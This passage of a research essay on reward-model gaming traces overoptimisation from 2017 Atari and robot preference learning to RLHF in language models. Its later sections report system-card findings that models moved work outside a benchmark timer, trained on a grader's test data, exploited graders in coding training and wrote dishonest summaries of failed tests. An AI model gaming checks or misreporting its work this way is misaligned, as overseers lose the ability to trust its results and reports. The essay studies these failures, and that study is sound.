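These experiments would be affordable. Testing four agent sizes with and without online labelling, with ten runs of each combination, would take 80 runs per game. With synthetic labels and at the 2017 price of about \$25 a run, that would cost about \$2,000 per game, though larger networks and longer runs would cost more.

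## How easy the tasks were

In the toy example, agents rarely gamed the reward when playing as intended earned a high reward or when the reward model's errors were small. Most of the tasks from 2017 probably met at least one of these conditions.

### Simple rewards and few moves

Christiano and colleagues remark in a footnote that the rewards in all eight robot tasks are second-degree polynomials of the network's inputs, so a simpler method could have learned them. With $n$ inputs, such a polynomial has $(n+1)(n+2)/2$ coefficients, including a constant that cancels out when people compare clips of equal length. The hopper's reward model has 14 inputs, which leaves at most 119 coefficients to find. A run with 700 labels therefore has about six labels per coefficient. The team had also simplified the reward by removing the penalty on motor forces.

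A simple true reward doesn't guarantee a safe reward model. The hopper's network had over 5,000 weights and could fit the same labels in many ways. Tien and colleagues' robot arm only had to move its tip to a target, yet it learned to fold up and spin.

Labellers could usually see what they needed to judge a clip. A second or two of video is enough to tell which robot is moving right faster, or whether an arm is near its target dot. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was happening, so the team chose the shortest clips for which judging time grew in proportion to length. In the robot tasks, comparing single frames worked much worse than comparing clips for the same number of labels. In the 2017 Atari games, ties never made up a large majority of the synthetic labels, so many labels still indicated which clip showed better play.

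The agents also had few ways to cause trouble. An Atari agent chooses from 18 joystick moves, and the hopper's agent controls three motors. They could influence the labellers only through the clips and couldn't alter the stored labels or the code that computed the reward, which ruled out reward tampering. The same limits applied in the 2018 test with frozen reward models, where agents gamed the reward in three games, so these limits can't have been enough to prevent gaming.

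### Help that the researchers removed

In some benchmarks, an agent can learn the task even from a useless reward, because of when episodes end. Suppose a hopper's reward model gives 1 at every step, whatever the robot does, and the episode ends when the robot falls. The 2017 robot tasks discounted rewards by 0.5% per step, so falling after 50 steps would be worth about 44 and staying up for 1,000 steps about 199. The agent would therefore learn to balance even though the reward model doesn't measure balance.

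The same trick works in some Atari games. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) note in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that a reward of 1 for each step alive is enough for a high score in Breakout. A reward that is always negative can help too. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes grid tasks that end only when the agent reaches the goal, so an agent can learn to reach it just to stop the penalties.

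Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) built two tiny tasks in *DERAIL* to expose this bias. In both, the agent can keep moving between two states or end the episode. Each step is worth 1 in one task and −1 in the other. Two implementations of a popular imitation algorithm matched the expert when steps were worth 1 and did worse than random when they were worth −1. A third implementation succeeded only when steps were worth −1.

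Christiano and colleagues hid falls and deaths from their agents, so a good score had to come from what the agents learned from the labels. Otherwise an agent might have scored well with a badly wrong reward model, and we could have learned little about gaming from its success. The agents still had some help, because an Atari game restarts when the player runs out of lives. Burda and colleagues also hid the ends of episodes, and their agents still avoided dying, which would have sent them back to a familiar part of the game.

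Hiding deaths doesn't always make a game harder. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) reports that in Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with an exploration bonus averaged 1,127 points when it received no signal for losing a life, and 143 when it did. In Seaquest, however, hiding the end of the game removed the agent's reason to surface.

The score display would have been another shortcut. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained networks to predict the game's reward with the score still on screen. They blurred one region at a time to see which regions affected the prediction. The score display mattered most in Seaquest, but the ball mattered most in Breakout, because Breakout updates its score display one step too late to be useful. When they removed the score after training, the Breakout predictions didn't change but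 the Seaquest predictions became much noisier.

A reward model that relied on the score display would be hard to game, since the digits normally change only when the game awards points. Blanking the display meant the network had to estimate reward from the play itself, which left more room for errors. The same applies to blanking the speedometer in Enduro, where points accrue with speed, and presumably to blanking the count of enemy ships in Beam Rider. These edits made gaming easier, so its rarity is better evidence than it would have been on the unedited games.

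### Good behaviour from useless rewards

One can measure how much help a benchmark gives by training agents on a reward that carries no information. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) did this for offline RL, in which an agent learns only from recordings. They replaced every reward in 17 standard datasets with either zero or the dataset's average reward. The table shows some of the results, averaged over three runs.

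| Recordings | True reward | All zero | All average | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mediocre play | 1,152 | 964 | 1,193 | 18 |
| Half-cheetah, mediocre play | 4,096 | 3,898 | 3,984 | −286 |
| Half-cheetah, random play | 11 | −48 | −49 | −286 |
| Merging traffic, random control | 160 | 86 | 85 | 117 |
| Medium maze, many destinations | 135 | 35 | 31 | 45 |

In 12 of the 17 datasets, training without the true reward reduced performance by less than 20%, by the paper's measure. Most of the exceptions were recordings of random behaviour or of trips to many different places. Shin and colleagues explain that many offline algorithms resemble imitation. With zero reward everywhere, the algorithm used for the table copies the recorded behaviour.

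Imitation isn't the whole explanation. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Li, Misra and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms on rewards that were zero, random or the negative of the true reward. On some hopper recordings, agents trained on these wrong rewards did much better than agents that imitated the recordings, and in a few cases better than agents trained on the true reward.

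Li and colleagues attribute this to a "survival instinct". Offline algorithms are usually pessimistic, meaning that they treat whatever lies outside the recordings as bad. The hopper recordings stop when the robot falls, so an agent can stay within the recorded situations only by staying upright. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm can learn a nearly optimal policy from a wrong reward if the recordings are slanted in this way. The half-cheetah recordings have no such slant because they all last 1,000 steps, and agents trained on them with wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitators. Agents also needed a better reward when the recordings came from a mixture of policies, since those recordings included both good and bad ways to stay within the data.

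Little of this applies to the 2017 agents. They learned by acting, had no recordings to stay close to, and received whatever reward the model predicted in unfamiliar situations. Li and colleagues stress that such agents lack this robustness. The finding applies more to the 2018 agents that learned from an expert's recordings.

In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), Brown, Goo and colleagues ran a control that is closer to the 2017 robot tasks. They trained a half-cheetah, a hopper and an ant on a learned reward plus the usual penalty on motor forces. The penalty alone didn't produce forward movement, so robots that learn by acting do need an informative reward.

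Agents could learn these tasks without new labels during training. Brown and colleagues learned the reward from ranked recordings, between 9 and 40 per robot task, and then froze it. Agents trained on it often did more than twice as well as the best recording, across a range of robot and Atari tasks. This is good evidence that a frozen reward model can be adequate for such tasks, given suitable data. The robot recordings came from successive stages of an agent's training, so they showed improvement, which the clips in the 2017 experiment with early labels presumably didn't.

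### Curious agents that score anyway

Burda and colleagues trained agents to play 48 Atari games without access to the score or to any signal that an episode had ended. They instead rewarded each agent for the error in its own predictions of what would happen next, which drives it towards unfamiliar situations. The agents scored more than a random player in 70% or 75% of the games, depending on how the system represented the screen.

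In Breakout, the pattern of bricks becomes harder to predict as the ball knocks them out, so a curious agent keeps hitting the ball and collects points along the way. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers tend to lead players from one new thing to the next, so that seeking novelty also raises the score. If so, many different rewards would teach an agent to play tolerably, and a reward model could contain quite large errors without ruining the score.

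This control is closer to the 2017 Atari runs than the offline ones, because its agents learned by acting, without help from the ends of episodes. It probably still exaggerates how easy the games are. Beating a random player is a low bar, and in some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents could do worse than random. Unlike a frozen reward model, curiosity also discourages loops, because an agent that repeats something learns to predict it and stops earning reward. A better control would repeat the 2017 runs with shuffled labels, but Christiano and colleagues don't report one.

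In Pong, the curious agents' games grew longer while their scores levelled off, because they were maximising bounces instead of points. The 2017 agents trained only on early labels also played long rallies. This similarity supports the view that the 2017 agents' reward model had learned too little about winning.

Pong isn't hard for an agent rewarded for winning. The agent in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) beat the computer opponent over 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent couldn't return. Once a reward model has learned to reward winning points, an agent with such a shot earns reward reliably, and an exploit would have to earn a very high reward to match it.

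### Games in which reward is rare

*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* sorts Atari games by how hard they are to explore. A game is easy if an agent can learn to score well by following its current policy and occasionally acting at random. The paper classes Beam Rider, Enduro and Seaquest as easy. It classes Hero and Qbert as hard games with frequent rewards, and Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye as hard games with rare rewards.

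The table compares this with a rougher measure of difficulty, the average score of an ordinary deep Q-learning agent trained on the true score. The agent trained for 200 million frames, equivalent to the 50 million steps of the 2018 runs. The expert is the tester who recorded the 2018 demonstrations.

| Game | Agent's score | Share of expert's score | Collapsed with frozen reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
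| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.02 | 0% | Yes |
| Private Eye | 70 | 0.1% | Yes |
| Seaquest | 1,181 | 1.6% | No |
| Qbert | 5,259 | 6% | No |
| Hero | 12,141 | 17% | Yes |
| Beam Rider | 4,653 | 29% | No |
| Enduro | 348 | 54% | No |
| Breakout | 86 | 226% | No |
| Pong | 15 | (higher) | No |

Breakout and Pong clearly belong with the easy games. Three of the four hard games therefore collapsed, and none of the five easy ones did. If three of the nine games had collapsed at random, the chance of all three being hard would have been 1 in 21. The classification predates the test by two years, so nobody drew it up to fit the result.

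Difficulty is still an imprecise guide to whether agents will game a learned reward. Ordinary agents fell further short of the expert in Qbert and Seaquest than in Hero, but performance collapsed only in Hero. Rare rewards can't explain the collapse, since Hero's rewards are frequent. It may matter more whether an agent can easily repeat something that resembles success. In Hero, an agent can narrowly miss a spider again and again, while Qbert allows fewer near misses because landing on a block changes its colour at once.

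A task can also be too hard for gaming to appear. Freire and colleagues tested the 2017 method on a path with ten junctions, where every wrong turn leads to a dead end and only the complete path earns a reward. An agent that turns at random succeeds once in 1,024 attempts on average. The method did worse than algorithms that learn from demonstrations, because it had to find the path before a labeller could prefer it. Results improved when the agent acted at random 10% of the time while generating clips, and when it received a bonus for behaviour the labeller had rarely seen.

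Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye were much like this path for agents without an expert's recordings. The recordings brought other agents close to keys and suspects. The reward model could then learn that these were valuable, and a later agent could collect reward for almost reaching them. Gaming may therefore be most likely in tasks of intermediate difficulty, where the agent can come close to succeeding much more easily than it can succeed.

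An agent that gets stuck on an exploit also loses more in hard games. *BYOL-Explore* (2022) uses the Atari score to measure how well a curious agent explores, because a large score requires visiting many different parts of a game. An agent that keeps repeating a near miss in one room earns almost none of that score, so its failure is easy to see. In an easy game, an agent with a similar exploit might lose only a few points, which would look like ordinary variation between runs.

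Gaming can also be invisible in the score when the exploit itself earns points. The 2016 classification lists Beam Rider and Seaquest as games with a "score exploit", where simple exploration finds a way to maximise points without achieving the game's stated objective. A reward model trained on synthetic labels would learn to favour such play too. The predicted reward and the score would rise together, so the run would count as a success.

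Easy tasks weren't enough to prevent failures. Training with only early labels gave poor results even in Pong and the robot tasks. When McKinney and colleagues trained new half-cheetah agents on frozen reward models, the agents often failed, although the true reward in that task is little more than forward speed.

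## Whether the result held for language models

In 2018, Leike and colleagues called gaming possibly the greatest weakness of reward modelling, but they took the early results as a sign that researchers can avoid it in practice. They pointed to agents that had done well with learned rewards in gridworlds, Atari games and simulated robotics. In all of these systems, the learned reward kept changing as the agent trained, so the examples supported only the narrower claim that gaming is avoidable while something keeps correcting the reward.

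Leike and colleagues wanted a method that would still work for agents with superhuman abilities in many areas, but they couldn't test this with simple games. A year later, OpenAI gave the method a harder test by applying it to language models, which are networks trained to predict text.

### Summaries that copied

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, started from a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights, over 400 times as many as the 2017 Atari agent. Several of them had worked on the Atari experiments, and they kept the same loop, except that labellers now chose the best of four texts instead of the better of two clips. They also added a penalty for leaving the starting policy. The policy trained on

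$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the predicted reward for writing $y$ in response to $x$, $\rho$ is the starting model and $\pi$ is the policy in training. Suppose training has made some summary 100 times as likely as before. For summaries of Reddit posts, $\lambda$ was 0.03, so the penalty is $0.03\times\ln 100\approx 0.14$. That is small next to the predicted rewards, which the team scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Even a summary that has become a million times as likely costs only 0.41. The penalty was meant to keep the text coherent and to keep the policy close to the kind of output that the reward model had learned to judge.

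The team compared collecting labels during training (online) with collecting them all from the starting model. In two style tasks, continuing a story happily or with vivid description, 5,000 comparisons were enough and the timing made no difference. Labellers preferred the online version 50% and 52% of the time. For summaries, with 60,000 labels, they preferred the online version for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles, according to the paper's table of results (its text gives 71% for Reddit). Summaries from the offline version were often inaccurate. The team could afford only a few runs, and warned that a similar gap on an automatic measure might be largely noise. Still, the pattern resembles Atari, where a frozen reward model was adequate in the easier games.

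Labellers also saw a much larger share of the policy's work than in Atari. The policy wrote two million summaries during training, and 60,000 labels cover at most 240,000 of them, or 12%. The policy still learned to copy whole sentences from the original, which it did 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news.

Labellers preferred the copied summaries to ones written by people for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. They liked summaries from a trivial program that copied the first three sentences even better. They had instructions to penalise inaccuracy and repetition, but none about copying. A copied sentence is usually true, and a labeller in a hurry can check it quickly. As with the robot hand, the reward model had probably learned what the labellers approved of, so more labels of the same kind wouldn't have stopped the copying.

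Judging text was also harder than judging clips. On four-way comparisons, where guessing gives 25% agreement, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time. They agreed with the hired labellers on 46% of the summaries of Reddit posts.

Ziegler and colleagues nevertheless decided to drop continuous labelling, mostly for practical reasons. A bug in any part of the system stopped the whole system, and by the time they spotted a careless labeller, the reward model might already have learned from the bad labels. They planned to work in batches instead, labelling some outputs, training the policy on a frozen reward model, then labelling the new policy's outputs and repeating. This would leave much longer gaps between corrections than the arrangement that had worked in Atari.

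### Summaries that got worse

OpenAI returned to summaries in 2020. *Learning to summarize with human feedback* used a set-up close to the one from 2017 but put far more effort into label quality, including hiring a few contractors in place of crowd workers. Stiennon and colleagues then trained several policies on one frozen reward model, varying the penalty for moving away from the starting point, so some policies moved much further than others.

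As long as the policies stayed fairly close to the starting model, people liked the summaries better as the predicted reward rose. Further out, people liked them less even as the predicted reward kept rising, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. This is overoptimisation, and the curve has the same shape as the one Karwowski and colleagues later derived for simple environments. Careful labelling hadn't prevented it. But the team saw the decline only by deliberately pushing the policy far from the starting model, and moderately trained policies wrote good summaries.

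### A formula for the rise and fall

Having people judge every stage of many training runs would be very expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion weights, much as the Atari teams had used the game score. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers to written instructions, and smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, learned from 90% of those comparisons. The researchers then trained the policy on a frozen proxy and recorded how the gold model scored its answers.

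They measured how far the policy had moved by its KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence from the starting policy. For each answer the policy writes, take the logarithm of how many times likelier that answer has become, then average over its answers. If every answer it now writes is 100 times as likely as it was at the start, the divergence is $\ln 100\approx 4.6$. The distance $d$ is the square root of this, about 2.1. With RL, the change in gold score followed

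$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ determines how quickly it wears off. To find the peak, set the slope to zero:

$$R'(d)=\alpha-\beta\ln d-\beta=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad d_{\text{peak}}=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$$

The score rises up to this distance and falls after it. Substituting the distance back gives a peak score of $\beta\,d_{\text{peak}}$. With the invented values $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$, the peak is at a distance of $e^{1.5}\approx 4.48$, with a score of about 1.79.

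| Distance $d$ | KL divergence | Change in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.48 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.18 | 148 | 0 |
| 16 | 256 | −1.74 |

The gain falls back to zero at a distance of $e^{\alpha/\beta}$, which is always about 2.72 times the distance at which it peaks. Gao and colleagues tried several formulas and kept the one that fit, so it describes the decline without explaining it. The formula also can't be right very close to zero distance, where its slope becomes infinite.

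They offer a partial explanation. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Picking answers with a high proxy score then raises the gold score by half as much as the proxy score, on average, because the other half of the proxy's gain is noise. The gold score still rises, so this kind of noise can't explain a decline. The proxy must also make systematic errors as the policy moves away from the answers the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers may be better among those original answers, and the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

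### What size changed

Larger reward models were harder to exploit. As the reward model grew, $\alpha$ stayed nearly constant and $\beta$ fell smoothly. In the example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 4.5 to 10.3 and raises the score there from 1.8 to 3.1.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons also raised gold scores and reduced overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two proxies that predict unseen labels equally well are equally robust, whatever their size and amount of data. That is more encouraging than the robot experiments of Tien and colleagues, where highly accurate reward models produced useless behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics, agrees with the robot results. It judges a reward model by whether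 it stays reliable in the parts of the output space that training will push the model towards.

Gao and colleagues trained policies of 1.2 and 6 billion weights on the same proxy and found, surprisingly, that the larger one didn't overoptimise more. It started out better and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the initial policy, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical. If the Atari agents had rarely gamed their rewards because their networks were small, one might expect the larger policy to overoptimise more.

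They acknowledge that this is weak evidence because they tried only two sizes. Both policies were also much larger than the Atari agent, about 700 and 3,500 times its size, so size could matter a great deal somewhere below a billion weights and hardly at all above it. They also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the trends might not hold once models could.

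They also tested a method that requires no training. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy writes $n$ answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. The divergence is at most $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, which is 5.9 for a thousand answers. The gold score followed $d(\alpha-\beta d)$, which also rises and then falls. This formula came from runs with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the result with 60,000. Best-of-$n$ closely resembles the toy example with 1,000 bad states, because if the policy occasionally produces answers with large errors, drawing more samples will find them without any training.

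### Labelling again, in rounds

Since none of these proxies received new labels, Gao and colleagues worked out what relabelling ought to do. Suppose that training covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, and that every stage follows the same formula. Adding up the stages gives

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha-\beta\ln\frac{d}{k}\Big)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d+\beta\ln k)$$

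so relabelling adds $\beta d\ln k$. In the example, four stages would move the peak four times as far out, to about 18, and multiply the score there by four, to 7.2. By this reckoning one could improve the policy without limit by relabelling often enough. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail when the stages became too short, and they hadn't tested whether $\alpha$ and $\beta$ really stay the same from stage to stage.

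Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested whether relabelling limits gaming of language models' rewards. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for the method in language models.) They used a policy of 410 million weights and a gold model of 7 billion, and did four rounds of labelling, reward-model training and policy training, mostly with eight runs per variant. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. In the best later rounds, it stayed positive even at that divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores shrank. Relabelling therefore limited gaming, but the improvement levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four.

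The best variant trained each reward model on all the labels collected so far, as the 2018 Atari system did. Unlike the Atari system, it also reset the policy to its starting point before each round. When the policy instead continued from the end of the last round, it couldn't recover from early overoptimisation. Its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even with newer reward models. Blending the old policy with its starting point worked better, though not for the runs that had gone most badly wrong.

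One reason Atari agents recovered, even though they trained for 500 rounds without a reset, may be that corrections arrived before they had gone far wrong. An Atari agent did a five-hundredth of its training on each version of the reward model, while Wolf and colleagues' policy did 6,000 updates on each. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety in the policy's outputs after so much training, which would also leave the labeller with few good answers to prefer. Early correction seems to be much easier than late correction, and the Atari runs with a continuing agent had tested only early correction.

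A year later, in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) returned to a training loop much like the one from 2017. Their policy was a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, and a larger model simulated the labeller. They updated the reward model and then the policy after every 64 labels. Their most efficient version needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the results of using 200,000 labels collected in advance on the starting policy's answers. They chose the pairs of answers to label in this version by finding where a hundred small networks disagreed most about which answer would win. A similar rule had sometimes made results worse in 2017.

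Frequent labelling alone didn't keep training stable. Earlier online methods would improve for a while and then "tank", and Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to the signal that trains the policy. They don't say that gaming caused the collapse, and it probably wasn't the main cause, because the constant only shifts the balance between encouraging good answers and discouraging bad ones, without correcting the reward model.

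*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a general shift in research from training reward models in isolation to improving them together with the policy, on the grounds that a fixed reward model makes distribution shift and gaming worse. Its method derives corrections to the reward model from the policy's latest outputs. This is cheaper than asking people, but when a reward model helps to correct itself, errors it cannot detect may remain.

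### Gaming in current models

Frontier models now learn from more than human preferences. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) finds gaming under three kinds of reward: people's judgements, another model's judgements, and programs that check the result, such as unit tests for code. Models trained on human judgements learn to be long-winded or to agree with the user. Models trained with checking programs can guess an answer and make up the reasoning, because the program checks only the answer.

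Laboratories report such behaviour in their own best models. According to *Reward Hacking*, Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's tests and risks, describes two tricks that no earlier model had shown. In one test, the model had to speed up some training code. It found that the timer didn't cover one of the functions and moved all the work there, so almost none of it was timed. In the other, it had to build a forecasting model, and it found the grader's test data and trained on that.

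Neither trick resembles the near misses in Atari, because agents found those by trial and error, while Claude could read the code around the task and work out where the measurement was weak. The tests also used a finished model, so they don't show how often training had rewarded such tricks.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 followed in June. According to a summary by the consultancy Digital Applied (2026), about 24% of training episodes in coding environments with a high risk of grader hacking involved some hidden awareness of being graded, and 6% were actively exploitative. These rates don't represent training as a whole, because they come only from high-risk environments. Digital Applied also reports that when asked to summarise a coding session in which tests had failed, the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared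 with 4.6% for Fable 5.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", where the model writes in its reasoning about how someone will grade or reward it. A few days after publication, OpenAI added a warning that seeing no failures in its tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings, a caution that would also have applied to the Atari agents in 2017.

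Most Atari agents trained on reward models played reasonably well, even though the models were very crude summaries of what labellers wanted. These early results count against Wang and colleagues' view that gaming is the inevitable result of reducing complicated human goals to a simple score and then optimising it hard.

### What changed between the games and language models

An Atari agent starts with random moves and has to find an exploit by chance before it can repeat it. A pretrained language model can already write flattery, pad an answer or edit a test file, so training only has to make these things more common. Short training is therefore a plausible reason why the Atari agents rarely gamed their rewards, but a much weaker safeguard for language models. Small networks are also a less convincing explanation, if Gao and colleagues' comparison of two policy sizes is any guide. But pretraining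 may also make it easier to learn what people want. Leike and colleagues suggested in 2018 that agents with broad knowledge of the world might need less feedback, because they would already have the relevant concepts. Consistent with this, 5,000 comparisons were enough for the style tasks.

Penalizing a policy for moving away from its starting point works much like shortening the training run. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so a stronger penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier. They caution that other settings might give a different result. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) notes that the penalty is still common but narrows what the policy can explore. These findings strengthen the view that limited training limits gaming. They also make the Atari results a little more impressive,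 because agents trained on labels alone rarely gamed the reward even without such a penalty.

The open-ended outputs of language models favour the explanation that the early tasks were easy. An Atari agent can choose among $18^{25}$ sequences of moves in a 25-step clip, about $10^{31}$, and many of them lead to nearly the same screens. GPT-2 builds text from 50,257 word fragments, so a summary of 75 fragments could take about $10^{352}$ forms. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but nobody has checked the reward model on gibberish. The text also goes straight into the reward model, with no game engine to rule out adversarial inputs.

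Online labelling depends on labellers who can tell good behaviour from bad, which is harder with text. The people who judged summaries approved of copying for as long as the policy copied, and a policy can also describe things that the labeller can't check. So the change isn't evidence against online labelling as the reason the Atari agents rarely gamed their rewards, but it does limit how far that explanation applies to text. The studies by Gao, Wolf and Asghari can't show how far, because each used a model as the labeller and then judged success by that same model.

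To address this problem, Leike and colleagues proposed training simpler assistants first. For an agent that writes novels, these would summarise the plot or check the grammar to help a person judge the novel. They left open whether the assistants' mistakes would grow or shrink from one generation to the next.

When rewards come from tests and programs, there is no online labelling unless someone watches for exploits and rewrites the tests. A fixed test is a frozen reward, and the Atari experiments with frozen rewards suggest that models would game it. The tricks reported in the recent system cards therefore fit the online-labelling explanation, but they are indirect evidence, because a faulty test is closer to the hand-written rewards of Pan and colleagues than to a reward learned from comparisons. Task difficulty also matters, because when a problem is beyond the model, a trick that passes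 the test is the only way to get reward.
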